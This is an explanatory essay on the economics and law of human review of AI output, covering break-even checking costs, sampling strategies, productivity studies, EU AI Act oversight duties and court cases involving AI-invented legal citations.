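The avoidable loss depends on what happens to an error that the reviewer misses. Suppose a wrong figure in an internal draft would cost $10,000 if nobody noticed it, but there is a 90% chance that a colleague will notice and fix it later for $100. Catching it now saves 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $1,090 on average, which is less than the $2,500 needed to justify the $30 review. If the same figure is about to go into a contract that nobody can amend, catching it saves the full $10,000, four times the break-even loss. The best time to check is therefore just before an irreversible step.

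When an AI agent does a task in several steps, an early mistake can also ruin the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models where to place checks in such tasks. If each step is right 70% of the time or less, the paper's model places a check at nearly every step.

Averages are a poor guide when one error could ruin an organisation, because a bankrupt company can't recover the loss from savings on later answers. An organisation can reasonably pay more than the rule suggests to avoid such a loss, as people do when they buy insurance. People disagree about whether to put a dollar figure on deaths and injuries, but anyone who skips the $30 review in the example to save money is in effect pricing the harm below $2,500.

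If n people use the same answer, the avoidable loss is n times as large, but the cost of checking stays the same. A $30 review isn't worthwhile to catch a study guide mistake that wastes $5 of one student's time, but it is when 1,000 students use the guide and the loss is $5,000. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, favours having a named tutor check the materials before release over leaving the checking to students, especially in large introductory courses, where it costs least per student. It also recommends counting this work in tutors' paid hours, because otherwise part of the saving is unpaid labour.

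### How long to keep looking

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one. After V minutes, the share of answers that still contain an undetected error is

e × exp(−V/κ).

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as this share times L/κ is above 1, with L now in minutes of work, so the reviewer should stop when the share falls to κ/L. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, and an error takes 10 minutes to repair now or 600 minutes to deal with later. The difference, L, is 590 minutes, so the reviewer should stop when the share falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

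| Model's error rate | Best checking time per answer | Answers that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, the reviewer checks until the error rate falls to 0.85%, below which more checking isn't worthwhile. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through unless its own error rate is below 0.85%. Making answers easier to check does reduce those errors. If finding an error took half as long, the reviewer would keep checking until the rate fell to about 0.42%.

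These results assume that someone who keeps looking is as likely to find an error in the tenth minute as in the first. Lijo found that the exact pattern does not hold under other assumptions, but too much trust still made work faster and worse. In the example, a reviewer who thinks a model is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes per answer but lose 33.5 minutes overall after counting the later damage. A reviewer who thinks the model is a tenth as reliable as it is loses only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable the model is should therefore lean towards checking.

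Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

### Why reviewers seldom know the numbers

Reviewers usually have to guess the inputs. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an AI's accuracy generally has to be estimated from answers that people have already verified, so someone has to check many answers before anyone can work out how much checking is worthwhile. Planting errors can give an estimate of the share a reviewer catches, but few reviewers have such an estimate.

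The effort a check will take is also hard to predict. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), it depends on how new the work is, what evidence exists and how much the reviewer knows, and the length of the answer doesn't predict it well. People misjudge how much time AI saves them even on trivial work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), AI slowed people down on five of 24 simple tasks, including naming the colour that white and black paint make.

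The person who decides whether to check an AI's answer has little reason to estimate the loss from an error if someone else would bear it. *AI Debt* describes how the burden of unchecked AI work often falls on the people who receive it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, one respondent said they spent more time reviewing code because colleagues had started using AI.

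Rough ranges are often enough to decide whether to check an answer. If the error rate is between 1% and 4% and the catch rate is between 30% and 80%, the break-even loss for a $30 review is between about $940 and $10,000. A reviewer can check anything with more than $10,000 at stake and skip anything below $940. Better estimates would change the decision only for answers in between.

### Checking a sample

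Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking everything. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

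This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches 60%, the 1% limit applies only to errors the reviewer would notice, and the limit for all errors is 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires checking about 500 answers without finding an error. At $30 each, that costs $15,000, compared with $300,000 for reviewing 10,000 answers.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, so the reviewer has to draw a larger sample before concluding that the rate is below 1%.

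Sampling is a poor safeguard against rare but very expensive errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $1 million. A sample of 300 answers has only a 3% chance of including such an error, so it will almost certainly miss the problem. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, checking every answer would save an average of $60 per answer (0.0001 × 0.6 × $1,000,000), twice the $30 cost of a review. Showing that such errors are rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks, or $900,000, even if reviewers missed nothing. In practice, reviewers would probably catch fewer than 60% of errors this rare, and at 30% the reviews would only break even.

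Errors can also cluster in one kind of work. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. One model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time on reconciliation, which meant checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions and, if not, finding the difference. Suppose a company uses this model for work that is 1% reconciliation, and the model makes no mistakes on the rest. The overall error rate is then about 0.7%, and a sample of 300 could contain no errors even though about two-thirds of the reconciliations are wrong. Sampling each kind of work separately would make this problem easier to detect.

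Answers from the same document can be wrong together too. If a reviewer checks 30 answers from each of ten documents, and misreading a document spoils all its answers, the sample is effectively ten documents. Finding no errors then shows only that the model misreads fewer than about 26% of documents.

A clean sample also goes out of date when the company updates the model or gives it new tasks. Continuing to check a small sample can reveal any change in the error rate. Suppose reviewers check 50 random answers a week, catch 60% of errors, and the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 5%. Their chance of finding at least one error in a week rises from 14% to 78%. They will probably notice within a week or two, but by then people will have used many of the wrong answers.

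### Choosing which answers to check

Reviewers who can't check every answer can get more out of their checking by prioritizing than by picking answers at random. They can start with the answers that would do the most damage if wrong, or with those that show warning signs, such as low confidence, a missing source or disagreement between two models.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Reviewers have time to check 200 answers and catch 60% of the errors in the ones they check. An error would cost $20,000 in 100 of the answers and $500 in the other 900, and errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose also that the 200 answers with the strongest warning signs include 12 of the 20 errors, and that $20,000 errors are as likely to be among them as $500 errors.

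| Answers checked | Errors caught, on average | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 2.4 | $5,900 |
| The 100 high-stakes answers and 100 others at random | 2.4 | $24,600 |
| The 200 with the strongest warning signs | 7.2 | $17,600 |

Checking the highest-stakes answers first catches no more errors than checking a random sample, but it avoids about four times as much loss. Checking answers with warning signs first catches three times as many errors, though most of them would cause little loss. An organisation that knows both the stakes and the warning signs should rank answers by the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause.

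Ahuja sorted outputs by the models' stated confidence, choosing a cut-off on half the cases and applying it to the other half. The target was at most 1% errors in the final output. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, people needed to review about 49% of the output. The target was met in 17 of 20 configurations, but in the other three, too many errors got through in the unreviewed output. On summaries of real financial filings, stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

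Sorting work by task could reduce the amount people need to review, even when models don't state their confidence. Ahuja overlooks this in concluding that, without stated confidence, people have to review everything. All the models were right every time they copied fixed fields out of documents, even without stating a confidence, so a company could establish this with a sample and then review that work much less.

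In the example, the 100 random low-stakes checks cost $3,000 and avoid only $600 of loss, but they're still useful. Reviewers who checked only the answers with warning signs would miss the eight errors among the other 800. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) suggests that people concentrate on research claims where the checking tools disagree or reach no clear result, but warns that a claim will appear sound if every tool misreads it in the same way. Random checks can find such errors, and can show when someone has marked an important answer as low-stakes.

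### What verification does to productivity

Time spent checking can cancel out the time AI saves. In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished in November 2026, Karen Feigh calls this the verification burden, citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Finding an error means correcting it and checking again, and she cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error when the fix took more work. Checking can also feel unproductive because it often finds nothing wrong. But Feigh doesn't think the research establishes a universal verification "tax".

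One of her main examples is a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had cut the time by 20%. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated.

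Feigh writes that completion times increased when a verification step was included, but the trial compared work with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from verification. The developers also had long experience with their projects, which left less for AI to add.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same group repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. AI tools have improved further since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours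 to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated how review affects savings on 220 professional tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. An expert needed H = 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's version took R = 109 minutes. If the model takes M minutes and its work is good enough with probability w, and the expert otherwise does the task from scratch, the average time is

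M + R + (1 − w)H.

GPT-5 finished its work in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as an expert, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The formula gives 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Using GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, was slower than working without AI. A model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if its work is good enough on more than 28% of tasks. Even if its work were always good enough, review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

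The calculation understates the benefit of using AI because an expert would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it also overstates the benefit by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used recorded times for the same 220 tasks and found that experts with AI took about 23% less time on a weighted average, including prompting, waiting, review and correction.

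Other studies found net gains. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators took a median of 90 minutes to review and correct details that an AI had extracted from a trial protocol, an hour less than extracting them by hand. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found an average time saving of 20%, but no clear saving on the first task.

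By contrast, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that AI drafts of patient reports matched physicians' usual quality but did not shorten review, because the physicians still had to verify everything. One likely reason for the difference is that a coordinator can compare each extracted detail with the protocol, while a physician has to judge whether the whole report suits the patient.

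Surveys are weaker evidence about time, particularly when an AI vendor runs them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google and the Ad Council, about 75% of Americans who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least sometimes. That figure doesn't show how long they spend checking. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time workers said they had saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with how much more they said they produced.

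Measured savings can also mislead if nobody counts the errors. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants with AI worked faster on a task chosen to be too hard for the AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Dividing the time saved per task by the increase in errors per task gives the time per error at which the saving disappears. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, the result is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if dealing with an error takes less than ten hours.

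## Do legal duties of human oversight work?

The law may require an organisation to review AI output even when skipping the review would save money. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) mentions similar but less specific rules in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

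### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. It does not cover most everyday use of chatbots. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *Article 14* in the European Commission's guide to the amended Act, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26, in the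 same guide, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which probably include the most common uses.

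None of these duties applies yet, so nobody knows how regulators will enforce them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amendment postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

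Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under the ruling, a decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even when an employee could have decided otherwise. They conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

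### Being present and being able to overrule

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why reviewers often can't do what organisations expect of them. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four things a reviewer needs, drawn from earlier research, and gives examples where each was missing.

| What the reviewer needs | A case where it was missing |
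|---|---|
| A usable way to intervene | Boeing 737 MAX pilots, with little training on an automatic system that pushed the plane's nose down, struggled to override it, and two planes crashed |
| Enough information to judge the output | Many doctors didn't understand IBM's Watson for Oncology well enough to challenge its cancer treatment recommendations |
| Authority to overrule | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or forbade staff from changing the category an algorithm had given a job seeker |
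| Aims that fit the role | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme approved automated debt notices without proper review, because managers set targets for the number of notices |

Reviewers also need time. Social media moderators, for example, often have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged.

It is hard to tell from a reviewer's decisions alone whether any of this is missing. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to the software or looked carefully and agreed.

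### Rules that expect too much of people

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms. The policies assume that people can notice an algorithm's errors and correct them, but Green argues that the research mostly shows they can't. In his view, the policies then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who reviews it. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

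An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS describes, supports Green's first claim. About 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One AI was designed to reduce discrimination and another was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

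But people sometimes succeed at this. The radiologists in the Swedish breast screening trial often overruled the AI, which helped keep false alarms low. They had expertise, time and the authority to disagree. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to establish, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have dropped the system, and others might have used it with no reviewer. But the EDPS shares the worry that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect a reviewer to catch its faults.

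The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to a failure tends to get the blame, even if they had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a show on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure drivers paid attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

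The AI Act's fines apply to companies, not individual reviewers. An employer can still blame a reviewer who had only 30 seconds per case. The EDPS therefore recommends that after a failure, investigators also examine the system's design, the number of alerts and the procedures.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 of the EU AI Act appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and makes the provider responsible for enabling human overseers to be aware of it. But the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and tiredness. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty. Article 26 can plausibly be read that way, but it does not explicitly require it.

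Awareness may not help much either, since even the physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI did worse when given flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice.

To prove a violation, a regulator might try to show that reviewers were biased, but one bad decision is weak evidence. Suppose attentive reviewers catch 60% of a system's errors and inattentive ones catch 10%. An inattentive reviewer is 2.25 times as likely as an attentive one to miss a given error (90% against 40%). If the misses are independent, an inattentive reviewer is about 58 times as likely to miss all five of five errors, which would be good evidence. But a regulator will rarely have five known errors from one person's work unless someone planted them. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images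 and tells screeners which ones they missed.

In many cases nobody agrees on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer who accepts the result may be deferring to the machine, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person doesn't show unfairness. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

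A provider can also avoid the duty by classifying its own system as posing no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this assumes the reviewer will judge independently, even though people can rely too much on a system that only supports their decision.

### What the duties can achieve

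These objections are strongest against the duty of awareness. The duty to let people override a system is easier to test, because an inspector can try the override. It also matters to people whose circumstances the software handles badly. If a benefit claimant's income records conflict, for example, a right to human review does little to help unless the official can change the result.

The duties also make it easier to hold organisations accountable. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep records, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine when decisions were made for signs of inattention. An official who approved 200 applications in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each, and a regulator could question that without proving anything about the official's state of mind.

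Oversight duties could also improve design. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, measures against automation bias have to work, so a warning label isn't enough. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with it. If courts accept this reading, providers would have a reason to test whether reviewers catch a system's errors before selling it. That would bring the Act closer to what Green proposes.

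A badly designed duty could also make reviewers reject too many outputs. The Act warns only about overreliance, so a provider might protect itself by casting doubt on every output, and reviewers could then start overruling correct ones. This would harm both the deployer and, for example, an applicant who is denied a loan that the system had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to have humans make the decisions.

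### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a favourable test of whether a duty to check works. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, looking up a case usually takes minutes, and judges can punish mistakes. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look for errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this kind of checking.

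In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such filings, the lawyers stood by the citations when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name was on an invented opinion.

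The case became famous, but others kept making the same mistake. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's US entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom.

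The worldwide numbers have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very large. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

These counts don't show the error rate of AI-assisted filings, because the database includes only filings that a court discussed and nobody knows how many others lawyers prepared with AI. If 10,000 AI-assisted filings lead to 100 cases one year and 100,000 lead to 200 the next, the count doubles while the rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The number of AI-assisted filings is hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* (2026) found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector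 flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Invented citations are easier to count in scientific papers, because researchers can check published references whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them.

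### Do the penalties work?

Courts' penalties for lawyers who filed AI-generated errors ranged widely in 2026. One lawyer was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course, and the judge wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In June a Canadian lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In November Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases,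 Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts.

Most penalties are much smaller. By Vaquill's count, about a fifth of the US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000. If a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a brief contains an invented case and an 80% chance that someone would notice, the expected penalty is $24, which pays for only a few minutes of a lawyer's time. The risk of suspension or a ruined reputation is probably a better reason to check. But people who represent themselves, who account for 59% of the US entries, have no licence to suspend.

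Penalties may have prevented some errors even though cases rose, because the database can't show how many lawyers checked their citations for fear of a penalty. Better tools, rather than penalties, could explain the recent fall in cases. Lawyers still need to check what these tools produce, including whether a real case supports the argument it is cited for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which research systems made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17–33%.

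Elish's worry about blame applies less to most of these lawyers, who chose the tool and could easily have checked its answers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a less clear case in Delaware, where three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. A court can thus uphold a reviewer's duty and still consider how little time the reviewer had.

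### The Deloitte refund

Clients can also make firms pay for unchecked work. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report, which reviewed a computer system that helps to penalise job seekers who don't meet their obligations, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a language model, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

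Deloitte missed the errors, and the department published the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed the errors because he knew the field. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar problem at another large consulting firm.

Rudge could find the errors because the report was public, just as opposing lawyers can look up each other's citations. A rejected job applicant usually sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the reviewer's reasons. The EDPS therefore says organisations must explain automated decisions clearly enough for the people affected to challenge them.
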